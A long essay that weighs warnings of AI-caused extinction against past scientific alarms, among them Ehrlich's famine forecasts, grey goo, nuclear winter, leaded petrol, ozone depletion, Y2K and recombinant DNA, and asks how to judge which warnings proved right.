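People who doubt that AI could cause human extinction have better precedents to cite than the panics over comic books and coffee houses. Scientists have predicted mass death before and explained how it would happen. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that population growth would cause enormous famines within a decade, and he was wrong. Engineers later warned of self-replicating machines that nobody has managed to build. In 1983 a group of scientists warned that smoke from a nuclear war would freeze the continents, and researchers still disagree about whether it would.

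### The reasoning of *The Population Bomb*

Ehrlich was a Stanford professor who studied butterflies and the plants they feed on. His book made him famous. According to The Conversation's *A long fuse*, it sold more than 2 million copies, and he appeared on the American television programme *The Tonight Show* more than 20 times.

*The Population Bomb* (Ehrlich, 1968) begins with the gap between birth and death rates. A country with 30 births and 10 deaths a year for every 1,000 people grows by 2% a year. The added people have children too, so the population doubles in about 35 years instead of 50. Ehrlich estimated that the world's population had once taken about 1,000 years to double and now took 35.

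Much of the change came from medicine. In Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, health workers began using the insecticide DDT against malarial mosquitoes in 1946. The death rate fell from 22 per 1,000 in 1945 to 10 in 1954. Birth rates in poor countries had not fallen as much, and more than 40% of their people were under 15 and would soon have children.

In 1966 the world's population grew by some 70 million without a matching increase in food, which left 2% less for each person. Farmers had begun planting new varieties of wheat and rice, but Ehrlich thought these could delay the problem by a decade or two at best. He argued that if birth rates did not fall, death rates would have to rise through famine, war or disease.

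Paul Ehrlich's worry was reasonable. Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms* calls his warnings overstated but plausible at the time, and older scientists had made similar ones. But Ehrlich went beyond his evidence when he attached dates to his predictions and presented them as certain. He died in March 2026, and hostile obituaries such as Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) compared his predictions with what had happened.

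| What Ehrlich wrote | What happened |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s (1968 edition), or in the 1970s and 1980s (1971 revision) | Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed several million people over the two decades |
| At least ten million people, mostly children, would starve in each year of the 1970s | The answer depends on whether one counts malnourished children who died of disease |
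| Nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate | The rate fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023, by Reason's figures |
| Poor countries showed no sign of moving to smaller families | Women worldwide had about five children each in the late 1960s and have a little over two now |

The death rate is the best test of the four because it includes deaths from every cause. A country with many young people will have a low death rate even if its people are not especially healthy. Life expectancy, which does not depend on the population's age mix, rose from 57 to 73 years over the same period.

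Critics sometimes overstate how wrong Ehrlich was. Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026) compares 29.7 million deaths from large famines in the 1960s with 1.1 million in the 2010s. Most of the 1960s deaths came from China's Great Leap Forward famine, which government policy largely caused and which ended years before Ehrlich wrote. The Free Press' *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong—but He Still Changed the World* reports that in 1968 he forecast an American life expectancy of 42 by 1980. That figure appears to come from "Eco-Catastrophe!", a 1969 magazine piece in which he imagined a possible future.

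### What Ehrlich missed

Ehrlich knew about the new crops but underestimated them. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970, and harvests in much of Asia kept growing for decades. Norman Borlaug, who bred the wheat, also underestimated it. When he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, he said the wheat had given humanity a breathing space of perhaps thirty years.

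Ehrlich's error about fertility was larger. He mocked people who welcomed falling birth rates, comparing them to someone who takes a slightly warmer night in December as a sign of spring. But the world's population growth rate peaked at about 2% a year in the late 1960s, when his book came out, and has since fallen by more than half. More than two-thirds of people now live in countries where women have too few children to replace the population. Ehrlich was right that population growth can't last forever, but it slowed because people chose smaller families, not because of famine, as he had expected.

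Plant breeders had worked on the new crops since the 1940s because they feared hunger, so earlier warnings about food may deserve some credit for preventing it. Ehrlich has a weaker claim to credit because he wrote that hundreds of millions would starve "in spite of any crash programs".

### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

The economist Julian Simon thought that human ingenuity would make resources cheaper, and in 1980 he offered to bet on it. Ehrlich accepted, together with the scientists John Harte and John Holdren. They chose $1,000 worth of five metals: chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay them the difference if the basket's inflation-adjusted price had risen by 1990, and they would pay him if it had fallen. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07, because the basket had lost more than half its value.

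Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, ran the same bet on the prices of the five metals over each of the 99 ten-year periods from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the time, with an average gain of 12.8%. The decade that he and Simon bet on was among the 15 worst for him, yet people still cite the bet as proof that fears of scarcity are groundless.

This weakens the bet as evidence for Simon but is not strong evidence for Ehrlich. The 99 periods overlap heavily because a span of 109 years contains only ten separate decades. An earlier check, which Kiel and colleagues cite, found that Simon would have won five of the twentieth century's ten decades by large margins, as well as a single bet over the whole century. Their own data end in 2008, after a steep rise in commodity prices. In 2020 Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy argued for measuring the metals' prices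 by the hours an average worker needs to earn them, and on that measure Simon would have won most of the bets.

Metal prices are also weak evidence about famine. They change with wars, recessions and cartels, as well as with scarcity. Ehrlich's central prediction, of famine, failed regardless of metal prices.

### What governments did about population

Much of the harm from the alarm over population came from the measures taken in response. From June 1975 to March 1977 Indira Gandhi governed India under a state of emergency, and her government set sterilisation targets for local officials. To meet them, officials withheld salaries, ration cards and licences from people who refused, and in some places the police rounded men up. Doctors sterilised about 2.7 million people in the year to March 1976 and about 8.3 million in the following year. An official inquiry later recorded more than 1,700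 deaths linked to the operations. Some people volunteered or wanted the payment, and nobody knows how many were forced.

China limited most couples to one child from about 1980 until the end of 2015, with exceptions that varied by place and period. In 1983, the harshest year, doctors carried out roughly 21 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions, by the health ministry's count. The government has claimed the policy prevented 400 million births. Many demographers reject that figure, partly because fertility had already fallen from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to fewer than three by the end of the decade, under earlier campaigns that were also often coercive.

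Writers disagree about how far Ehrlich was to blame for repression. According to the subtitle of Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*, his book triggered repression around the world. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, makes the milder claim that Ehrlich's emphasis on population influenced oppressive policies.

Ehrlich supported coercion. In the prologue to his book, he called for population control "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". He also recommended compulsory sterilisation for India, calling it "coercion in a good cause" (EBSCO, *The Population Bomb Is Published*). According to Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, he wanted the United States to help by sending helicopters and surgical instruments. But he was endorsing an existing proposal by an Indian minister, Sripati Chandrasekhar, to require sterilisation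 for men with three or more children.

Historians tend to blame a wider movement. Matthew Connelly, in *Fatal Misconception* (2008), traces population control through decades of work by foundations, United Nations agencies and national governments. India had run a family planning programme since 1952, and President Lyndon Johnson was using food aid to press it on population before Ehrlich's book appeared. In China's case, the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh stresses the role of Song Jian, a missile scientist who learned of European work on the limits to growth at a conference in 1978 and applied similar methods to China's population. Other scholars put more weight on party leaders, who had tightened limits on births throughout the 1970s.

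In The New York Review of Books, the economist Amartya Sen used Ehrlich's book to illustrate a less direct influence. He argued that people who think of population as a bomb about to explode look for emergency solutions and begin to treat parents as a danger to be controlled, instead of as reasonable people with a common problem. Sen's argument and Connelly's history both reduce Ehrlich's personal share of the blame, but they do little to excuse the alarm itself, because many other respected people were spreading it and acting on it.

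### The comparison with Eliezer Yudkowsky

Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares Ehrlich with Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher. Ehrlich said the end would come within 15 years. Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that the most likely result of building superhuman AI is that everyone on earth will die. The essay portrays both men as fatalists who persuaded intelligent people and could not admit error. It blames Ehrlich's ideas for forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, and suggests that restrictions on AI would kill people by delaying new medicines.

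The essay also raises the question of how long Yudkowsky would wait without a disaster before conceding that he was wrong. Ehrlich gave dates for his predictions, so people could check them and see that they had failed. Yudkowsky has made dated predictions about technology, but he now avoids giving a year for the arrival of superhuman AI. Leaving out the date makes a forecast harder to refute but no more likely to be true.

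People who reject the comparison argue that the remedies differ. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a longer version of the Time article, Yudkowsky asked governments to agree on a ban on large training runs and to track all sales of the specialised chips that AI needs. Such rules would involve no surgery and would apply mainly to a few companies and their suppliers. A government that changed its mind could let the companies start again, whereas many of the men sterilised in India could never have another child.

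The reply is sound for chip tracking but weaker for enforcement. Yudkowsky also wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and should fear a war less than a breach of the ban. One commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* objected that he would apply this to countries that had never signed the agreement, which is not how treaties work. If the warning were false, a war fought because of it would be far worse than a delay to new products.

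The difference in remedies affects only how much harm a wrong forecast would do. To judge whether Yudkowsky is wrong, one has to compare the forecasts. Ehrlich had decades of data on births, deaths and harvests, and he still missed two trends that were already under way. Yudkowsky reasons about machines that do not yet exist. A sceptic can say that Yudkowsky therefore has even less evidence than Ehrlich had, while a defender can say that Ehrlich's failure to foresee crop yields is not evidence about machines.

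### Self-replicating machines

The engineer K. Eric Drexler set out the idea of molecular machines for a general audience in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined assemblers, tiny devices that would build things, including copies of themselves, by putting molecules in place one at a time. If each copy took 1,000 seconds, one assembler would become more than 68 billion after ten hours, or 36 doublings. Drexler calculated that in less than two days the assemblers would outweigh the earth, if they did not run out of material first.

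Eric Drexler was concerned that self-replicating machines able to feed on ordinary matter could consume the living world before anyone stopped them, a scenario that became known as the grey goo problem. The machines would eventually run out of raw materials, just as the growing population in Paul Ehrlich's warnings would run out of room.

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought fears about nanotechnology to a wider public with his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in Wired in April 2000. He grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because all three might produce things that copy themselves, and small groups might be able to use them. He argued that a replicator, unlike a bomb that goes off once, can keep multiplying. He proposed that humanity give up research in the most dangerous areas. Joy had spent his career building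 computers, so critics could not dismiss his warning as an outsider's fear.

The chemist Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, replied in 2001 that assemblers were impossible. He argued that to control a chemical reaction, a machine would have to manage many atoms at once in a space too small for all the fingers it would need. The fingers, themselves made of atoms, would also stick to the atoms they were moving. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that the ribosomes in living cells already build complicated molecules piece by piece. Smalley responded that ribosomes work in water and can make only a limited range of materials. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could confidently predict what such systems would eventually be able to do.

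In a 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix, Drexler himself argued that a grey goo accident was unlikely. He reasoned that factories using molecular machines would not need devices that could copy themselves in the wild, and that a runaway replicator would be difficult to build and pointless for a manufacturer. He considered deliberate misuse, especially in weapons, a more serious concern. He also said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". No one has built an assembler of the kind he described.

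Some critics think the warnings about nanotechnology are the closest match to concern about AI. In both cases, technically trained people warned about a technology that did not yet exist and thought it might multiply or improve itself beyond human control. Around 2005 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an advocacy group that Phoenix had co-founded, warned of arms races, expected the technology within a decade or so, and wanted a single international body to control its development. Advocates of strict controls on AI now make similar proposals. Some of the same people have also been involved in both debates. Yudkowsky took nanotechnology very seriously, and Drexler, who is more moderate, now writes about AI and argues that highly capable systems need not be agents with goals of their own.

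Nanotechnology and AI are less alike in how far the technology has advanced. Research on assemblers stalled before anyone had built even a crude one, whereas AI companies already sell systems that write software and answer questions in most fields, and those systems have been improving quickly. The nanotechnology case shows that an argument can be consistent with known physics and still depend on engineering that people cannot do. For AI, the comparable uncertainty is whether present methods can produce systems that outperform people at nearly everything and escape human control.

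### Nuclear winter

Carl Sagan and four colleagues published the best-known paper on nuclear winter in Science in December 1983. They modelled a 5,000-megaton nuclear war and argued that burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere. Sunlight would heat the dark soot, making it rise above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The soot would block the sun, and temperatures inland would drop to between −15 and −25 °C within weeks. In a companion paper, Ehrlich and other biologists wrote that they could not rule out human extinction.

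The first nuclear winter model had no oceans, winds or seasons. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling, which people came to call a nuclear autumn. They judged human extinction extremely unlikely but still expected severe damage to harvests.

In 1991 retreating Iraqi soldiers set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Sagan had warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across South Asia. It darkened the sky and cooled the area around the Gulf, but most of it stayed low and washed out within weeks. Sagan later admitted the mistake. Ben Landau-Taylor, writing in Palladium, counts the episode against the whole theory of nuclear winter. It refutes Sagan's forecast for Kuwait, but separate wells burning in a desert are not much like a burning city, and defenders of the theory say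 the plumes were too weak to lift themselves.

Landau-Taylor also cites the smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017, which he says dissipated much faster than the models predicted. The measurements support both sides. Pengfei Yu and colleagues reported in Science in 2019 that sunlight lifted the smoke from 12 to 23 kilometres within two months, the mechanism Sagan's group had proposed. But the smoke also disappeared about 40% sooner than a standard model implied, which Yu's team attributed to chemical reactions that destroyed its organic part. Soot from cities would probably contain less organic material.

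The main dispute now is over how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In a 2022 paper in Nature Food, Lili Xia and colleagues assumed up to 150 million tonnes from a war between the United States and Russia, and estimated that more than 5 billion people could die, mostly of hunger. In 2018, a team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated fires from a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cause a nuclear winter. Alan Robock and others who expect severe cooling replied that the simulation assumed too little fuel on the ground and stopped after 40 minutes. Researchers at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found in 2020 that the amount of soot reaching the stratosphere depends heavily on how much fuel there is to burn.

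At the request of Congress, a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the evidence and reported in 2025. It examined each step from nuclear explosions to fires, smoke, climate and food supplies, and found large uncertainties, including how much fuel would burn and how high the smoke would rise.

Nuclear winter does not belong on a list of failed predictions, because the scientists were predicting the effects of a nuclear war and there hasn't been one. Their original temperature estimates were probably too low, and Sagan was wrong about Kuwait, but in some current models a nuclear war could still cause a famine that kills billions.

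### From "possible in principle" to "soon"

Landau-Taylor's essay explains such warnings in general terms. Intellectuals first describe a process that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their logic is usually sound. Some then try to reach the public with a vivid account of how this could happen within a decade or two. That account needs looser assumptions, which careful writers state openly. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the story without the qualifications. After twenty or thirty years without a catastrophe, most people lose interest, though nobody has refuted the original argument.

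He thinks the error is to jump from "possible in principle" to "soon" without justification. He accepts that superhuman AI could be dangerous but objects to the claim that it is close. One of his examples is a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on when transformative AI might arrive. To make the analysis easier, it assumed a path that she called relatively unrealistic. Another is *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. According to a note added later, 2027 had been the writers' single most likely year for human-level AI, while their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032.

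Ehrlich fits this account very well. He first shows that current growth rates would produce an impossible sixty million billion people in about 900 years. A few pages later he writes that the next nine years will probably tell the story. He based this shift from centuries to years largely on the bad harvests of 1965 and 1966, and it was he, not journalists, who dropped the qualifications. Nanotechnology fits too, since the claim that physics allowed assemblers turned into forecasts that they would arrive within a decade or two. Landau-Taylor, however, regards grey goo as a fear that never caught on with the public.

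Landau-Taylor's account does not fit nuclear winter. Nuclear weapons already existed in 1983, and the theory did not depend on a war being near. If the theory was wrong, it was wrong about soot. His account also does not fit the fear of air war in the 1930s, which he describes at length. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin told the British Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air attack. The war he predicted began seven years later. He overestimated how much it would destroy, although by Landau-Taylor's estimate it killed around 7% of Europe's people.

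The argument is most useful for testing claims about when dangerous AI will arrive. Someone who says it is near should be able to explain what supports the date and what could slow progress, just as better crops and smaller families undid Ehrlich's forecast. But Landau-Taylor also needs evidence about timing. He writes that the technology of 2026 does not seem especially close to destroying civilisation, but also that we cannot tell whether to fear such a disaster in five years or five hundred. Even if the forecasts are worthless, as he claims, that is not evidence that dangerous AI is far away.

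### Harper's history of extinction panics

Landau-Taylor dates popular fear of technological apocalypse to the end of the First World War. *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* (Harper, 2024) concentrates on the same period but also describes earlier panics, including one in early nineteenth-century England that followed discoveries about fossils and geology. Tyler Austin Harper, who teaches environmental studies at Bates College, thinks such fears flare up when science, technology and politics change quickly, and fade as people get used to the changes.

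The 1920s resemble the present in several ways. People had lived through a pandemic and a terrible war. In the Czech writer Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, intelligent robots exterminate humanity. When it opened in Tokyo, the biologist Makoto Nishimura was so alarmed that he set out to build a benevolent robot. The novelist R. Austin Freeman argued that dependence on machines was degrading the species. Neither fear came true at the time, and Harper notes that predictions of machines replacing human workers failed again in the 1960s and 1980s.

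Fears about weapons have proved more accurate. In his 1924 essay "Shall We All Commit Suicide?", Winston Churchill wondered whether a bomb the size of an orange might one day have the force of a thousand tons of explosive and destroy a township. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima 21 years later was much bigger, but it had the force of about 15,000 tons. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote in 1925 that if people could use the energy inside the atom, he knew of nothing short of divine intervention that would save them from annihilation. People have since learned to use that energy and have so far survived.

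Harper describes many of these episodes as elite panics, in which prominent people spread fears that reflect anxiety about losing their position. The population alarm fits this description, since professors and foundations in rich countries raised it and most of the harm fell on poor people in other countries. Nuclear winter does not fit the description well, because Sagan and his colleagues were attacking their own government's weapons policy. Joy's essay does not fit well either, because he was a successful technologist asking his own profession to give up some of its work.

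Sceptics who cite Harper should note that he also wants governments to cooperate internationally on AI and other existential risks. He says that some Cold War fears had a real basis and that today's problems are new. He thinks fatalism is the dangerous part of a panic, because people who believe disaster is certain stop trying to prevent it. His example of a useful response is the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Less than a year after Churchill had warned about poison gas, governments agreed not to use chemical or biological weapons in war.

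## Warnings that proved right and disasters that were prevented

Lists of failed predictions leave out the warnings that came true. In the 1920s two American scientists warned that leaded petrol would slowly poison the public, and it did. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in spray cans would thin the ozone layer, and governments restricted them before most of the damage had happened.

### How to score a warning

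A warning is fairly easy to judge if the harm occurs. The people who gave it deserve credit if the harm came from the cause they named and was of roughly the kind and size they described.

If people acted and the harm did not arrive, one has to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Nobody can observe that, but four kinds of evidence help:

- Mechanism: scientists have confirmed, by experiment or measurement, that the suspected cause can produce the harm.
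- Early damage: some of the harm appeared before people acted.
- Response: people did enough, and soon enough, to explain why the rest never came.
- Comparison: places or systems where nobody acted fared worse. If there are none, a model that researchers have tested against real data may have to take their place.

The burden of proof lies with whoever claims a precaution worked. Otherwise people could credit every year without a disaster to their own precautions, and nobody could prove them wrong.

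### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, a fault in which fuel burns unevenly and wastes power. Petrol stations began selling the mixture in 1923. In October 1924 workers making the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey started to hallucinate, and five of them died. Several cities and states banned leaded petrol, and the US Surgeon General called a conference for May 1925.

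Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, but the dispute was over whether the small amounts in exhaust fumes would hurt anyone. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly every driver would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading authority on industrial poisons, told the conference that even if a company could control lead inside a factory, nobody could control it along a whole highway.

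The companies replied that the dead men had handled the concentrated additive, something drivers would never do, and that nobody had shown any harm to the public. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, called it an apparent gift of God because it would make the world's oil last longer. The Surgeon General appointed a committee, whose researchers examined 252 drivers, garage workers and other men in Ohio. In January 1926, after about seven months, the committee reported that it had found no good grounds for a ban. It added that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and asked for further studies at public expense, but the government did not fund them. For the next four decades, most of the money for research came from the industry.

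Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, did much of that research, and he held that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount, so the people Kehoe had taken as normal were contaminated too. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and his colleagues reported that children with more lead in their milk teeth scored lower on intelligence tests. Needleman later co-wrote the chapter on leaded petrol in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case studies on hazards that governments were slow to address.

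American refiners began to reduce the lead in petrol in the 1970s, and the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

In 2022 Michael McFarland, Matthew Hauer and Aaron Reuben calculated in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had had harmful levels of lead in their blood as young children, and that lead had reduced the population's IQ by a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 per person. The total is uncertain because the researchers had to infer exposure from petrol sales for people born before national blood surveys began, and because some of the lead in children's blood came from paint and pipes. Even a much smaller figure would vindicate Hamilton and Henderson,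 who correctly identified the cause and how it entered the body but did not foresee that the main damage would be to children's intelligence.

An observer in 1935 would probably have judged their warning a false alarm. The newspapers had lost interest, an official committee had found no reason for a ban, and drivers liked the product. Grady and Castro use these signs to identify the last stage of a panic, when people laugh at the old fears. When the danger is a slow poison, people can reach that stage decades before there is evidence of the harm.

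### The ozone layer

Ozone in the stratosphere, mostly between 15 and 35 kilometres up, absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage crops. In the 1970s manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, partly because the gases hardly react with anything and seemed safe.

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in Nature that this stability was the problem. They reasoned as follows:

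1. CFCs do not dissolve in rain or break down in the lower atmosphere, so they build up there and drift into the stratosphere over many years.
2. High in the stratosphere, strong ultraviolet light splits the molecules and releases chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The product meets a free oxygen atom and gives the chlorine back: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

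The chlorine atom comes out of the reaction unchanged, so one atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a more stable compound. Because CFCs last for decades, ozone loss would continue long after factories stopped making them.

DuPont, the largest manufacturer, said the theory was speculative and promised to stop production if scientists produced credible evidence of harm. The doubters had a reasonable argument, since nobody had yet measured a loss of ozone and the forecasts kept changing. Panels of the US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss from continued emissions at about 7% in 1976, 16.5% in 1979, 5 to 9% in 1982 and 2 to 4% in 1984. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but world production was rising again by the early 1980s.

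In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this ozone hole, because the modellers had left out clouds. In the Antarctic winter a ring of wind, the polar vortex, traps air so cold that clouds form in the stratosphere. Reactions on cloud particles turn chlorine from stable compounds into forms that destroy ozone once sunlight returns. In 1987 researchers flew instruments into the hole and found that ozone dropped sharply where chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the equations above, rose. Molina and Rowland had correctly identified the cause, but the damage over Antarctica was far worse than they had expected.

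Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while the flights were still going on. It required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a phase-out. Every country has since ratified it. According to the WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025), the amount of ozone-destroying chemicals over Antarctica has fallen about a third of the way from its 2000 peak to its level before the ozone hole appeared.

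The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme assess the ozone layer every four years. In 2022 they expected it to return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. They have released the executive summary of their next assessment, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that researchers now expect the hole to recover later, by the 2070s. One reason for delay is that the Montreal Protocol exempts CFCs and similar chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. Governments allowed this on the assumption that only 0.5% would leak, as Reimann, Western and colleagues explain in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric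 Ozone Layer* (2026). Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) adds space debris as a second cause and puts the possible delay at up to a decade.

### A world without the protocol

Researchers use computer models to estimate how the Montreal Protocol affected the ozone layer, because there is no second atmosphere without the treaty to compare with ours. They first run a model with the actual emissions and check whether it reproduces the ozone levels that satellites and ground stations measured. Then they run it again as if there had been no treaty, and the difference between the two runs is their estimate of the treaty's effect.

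Paul Newman, an atmospheric scientist then at NASA, led the best-known study of this kind in 2009. His team simulated a world in which CFC production grew by 3% a year from the 1970s. By 2065 that world had lost two-thirds of its ozone, and summer sunlight in a city such as Washington could burn skin in about five minutes.

This study's weak point is its assumption that nobody would have reacted for 90 years. Governments would surely have acted before 2065, so the treaty probably made them act sooner. Shorter projections depend less on this assumption. In 2015 Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues estimated that without the Montreal Protocol, the Antarctic ozone hole would have been about 40% larger by 2013.

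People need a model even to judge the recovery, as the NOAA (2026) figures for this year's ozone hole show. The hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres at the peak of the season. In 2025 it had been one of the smallest in decades. An unusually large polar vortex caused the increase, though someone who looked only at these two years might conclude that the treaty was failing. Newman estimates that the hole would have been one to two million square miles (2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres) larger with the chemical levels of 2000. The UN's Ozone Secretariat adds that the ozone inside it was less depleted than in the worst years of the early 2000s.

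The evidence that the controls prevented a disaster is unusually good. Researchers measured the chemistry directly, serious damage appeared before the controls took effect, and chlorine levels rose and fell with emissions, as the theory implied.

### The year 2000 bug

When computer memory was expensive, programmers saved space by storing years as two digits. For someone born in 1960, a program that calculated age by subtraction would give 39 in 1999 (99 − 60) but −60 in 2000 (00 − 60). Some programs would crash, and others would keep running but give wrong answers. This was the year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Some failures came early. In 1997 a grocer in Michigan sued the supplier of his tills, which crashed whenever a customer paid with a card that expired in 2000.

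The US Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and government spent about $100 billion on the Y2K computer problem. Worldwide estimates ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion, though some of that money bought new computers that would soon have been needed anyway. Some commentators predicted power cuts, food shortages and plane crashes.

Little went wrong on 1 January 2000. A ground station for American spy satellites could not process images properly for a few days. A hospital computer in Sheffield got the ages of pregnant women wrong, and staff mistakenly told more than 150 of them that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The hospital did not discover the error for months.

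A natural experiment supports the view that Y2K was an overreaction. Italy, Russia and South Korea started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain. The American government expected such serious breakdowns in Russia and Ukraine that it let embassy staff leave. Yet these countries had hardly more trouble than those that had spent heavily. Many small businesses and schools that had done nothing also managed. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that for many systems it would have been cheaper to wait and repair whatever broke. Consultants had made money from the alarm, and managers who feared lawsuits had no reason to question it.

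Engineers who worked on the Y2K problem reply that they found and corrected many real faults, and that countries that did little still benefited from work done elsewhere. Microsoft, IBM and other companies sold corrected software worldwide. By 1999 engineers had learned that most of the chips in lifts, pumps and power stations didn't use the year, so late starters could skip much of the work. Russia also relied less on computers. All this makes it hard to judge the value of the repairs by comparing countries that did a lot with countries that did little.

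Some Y2K warnings hold up better than others. The predictions of falling aircraft and widespread power cuts look like a false alarm, because many of the chips in machinery went unrepaired in many countries and kept working. But banks, insurers and government departments in the richest countries ran their own huge computer programs, some of them decades old, which no outside supplier could fix for them. No comparable group left such programs unrepaired to show what would have happened, but the fault was simple arithmetic, and engineers could reproduce it by setting a test computer's clock forward. These repairs very probably prevented something serious, though it would have been months of wrong bills and missing payments, not the collapse of society. Nobody has shown that the job needed all the money spent on it.

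### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria, which then copied it. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to suspend certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks. They worried that bacteria might acquire resistance to antibiotics or carry cancer genes into people. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* notes that the work needed only benchtop equipment in ordinary city laboratories, so neighbours as well as staff might be exposed. Most researchers complied.

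About 140 people, nearly all biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to keep the ban on the most dangerous experiments and to allow others under precautions that matched the estimated risk. The precautions included sealed laboratories and strains of *E. coli* too weak to survive outside them. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these proposals into rules for the research it funded.

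The Asilomar conference, which many people cite as proof that scientists can regulate themselves, was a small part of a longer process, according to Issues in Science and Technology. On the evening the NIH announced its rules for recombinant DNA research, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on whether Harvard and MIT should do the research at all. A board of local citizens then met twice a week through the autumn. In February 1977 the city allowed the research but required a biohazards committee and regular inspections that went beyond the federal rules.

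Meanwhile the evidence was reassuring. At a workshop in 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily become an epidemic germ, whatever genes it carried. A team led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin tested the worst fear directly by putting the DNA of a virus that readily infects mice into weakened bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. Almost none of the mice became infected. The NIH relaxed its rules from the end of 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Biologists have since done a great deal of this work without causing an epidemic.

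The alarm over ordinary gene-splicing was therefore false, and it hindered research. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a British military laboratory because American rules required stricter containment than Harvard could provide. James Watson soon regretted signing the 1974 letter.

The precaution was reasonable on the evidence available in 1974, even if it turned out to be unnecessary. Nobody had yet done the mouse experiment, and an escaped germ could not have been recalled, whereas a pause of some months could easily be ended. The warning may also have been right about the experiments that remained restricted, such as putting genes for deadly toxins into bacteria. Hardly anyone did those without precautions, so the case provides little evidence about how dangerous they were.

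### The review of 88 alleged false alarms

Critics of regulation have compiled long lists of false alarms. Hansen and Tickner checked the entries one by one in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published in 2013 in the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*. The precautionary principle is the idea that governments may act against a serious danger before anyone has proved it. The editors of the first volume had asked industry representatives for examples of such action that turned out to be needless, but received no suitable ones.

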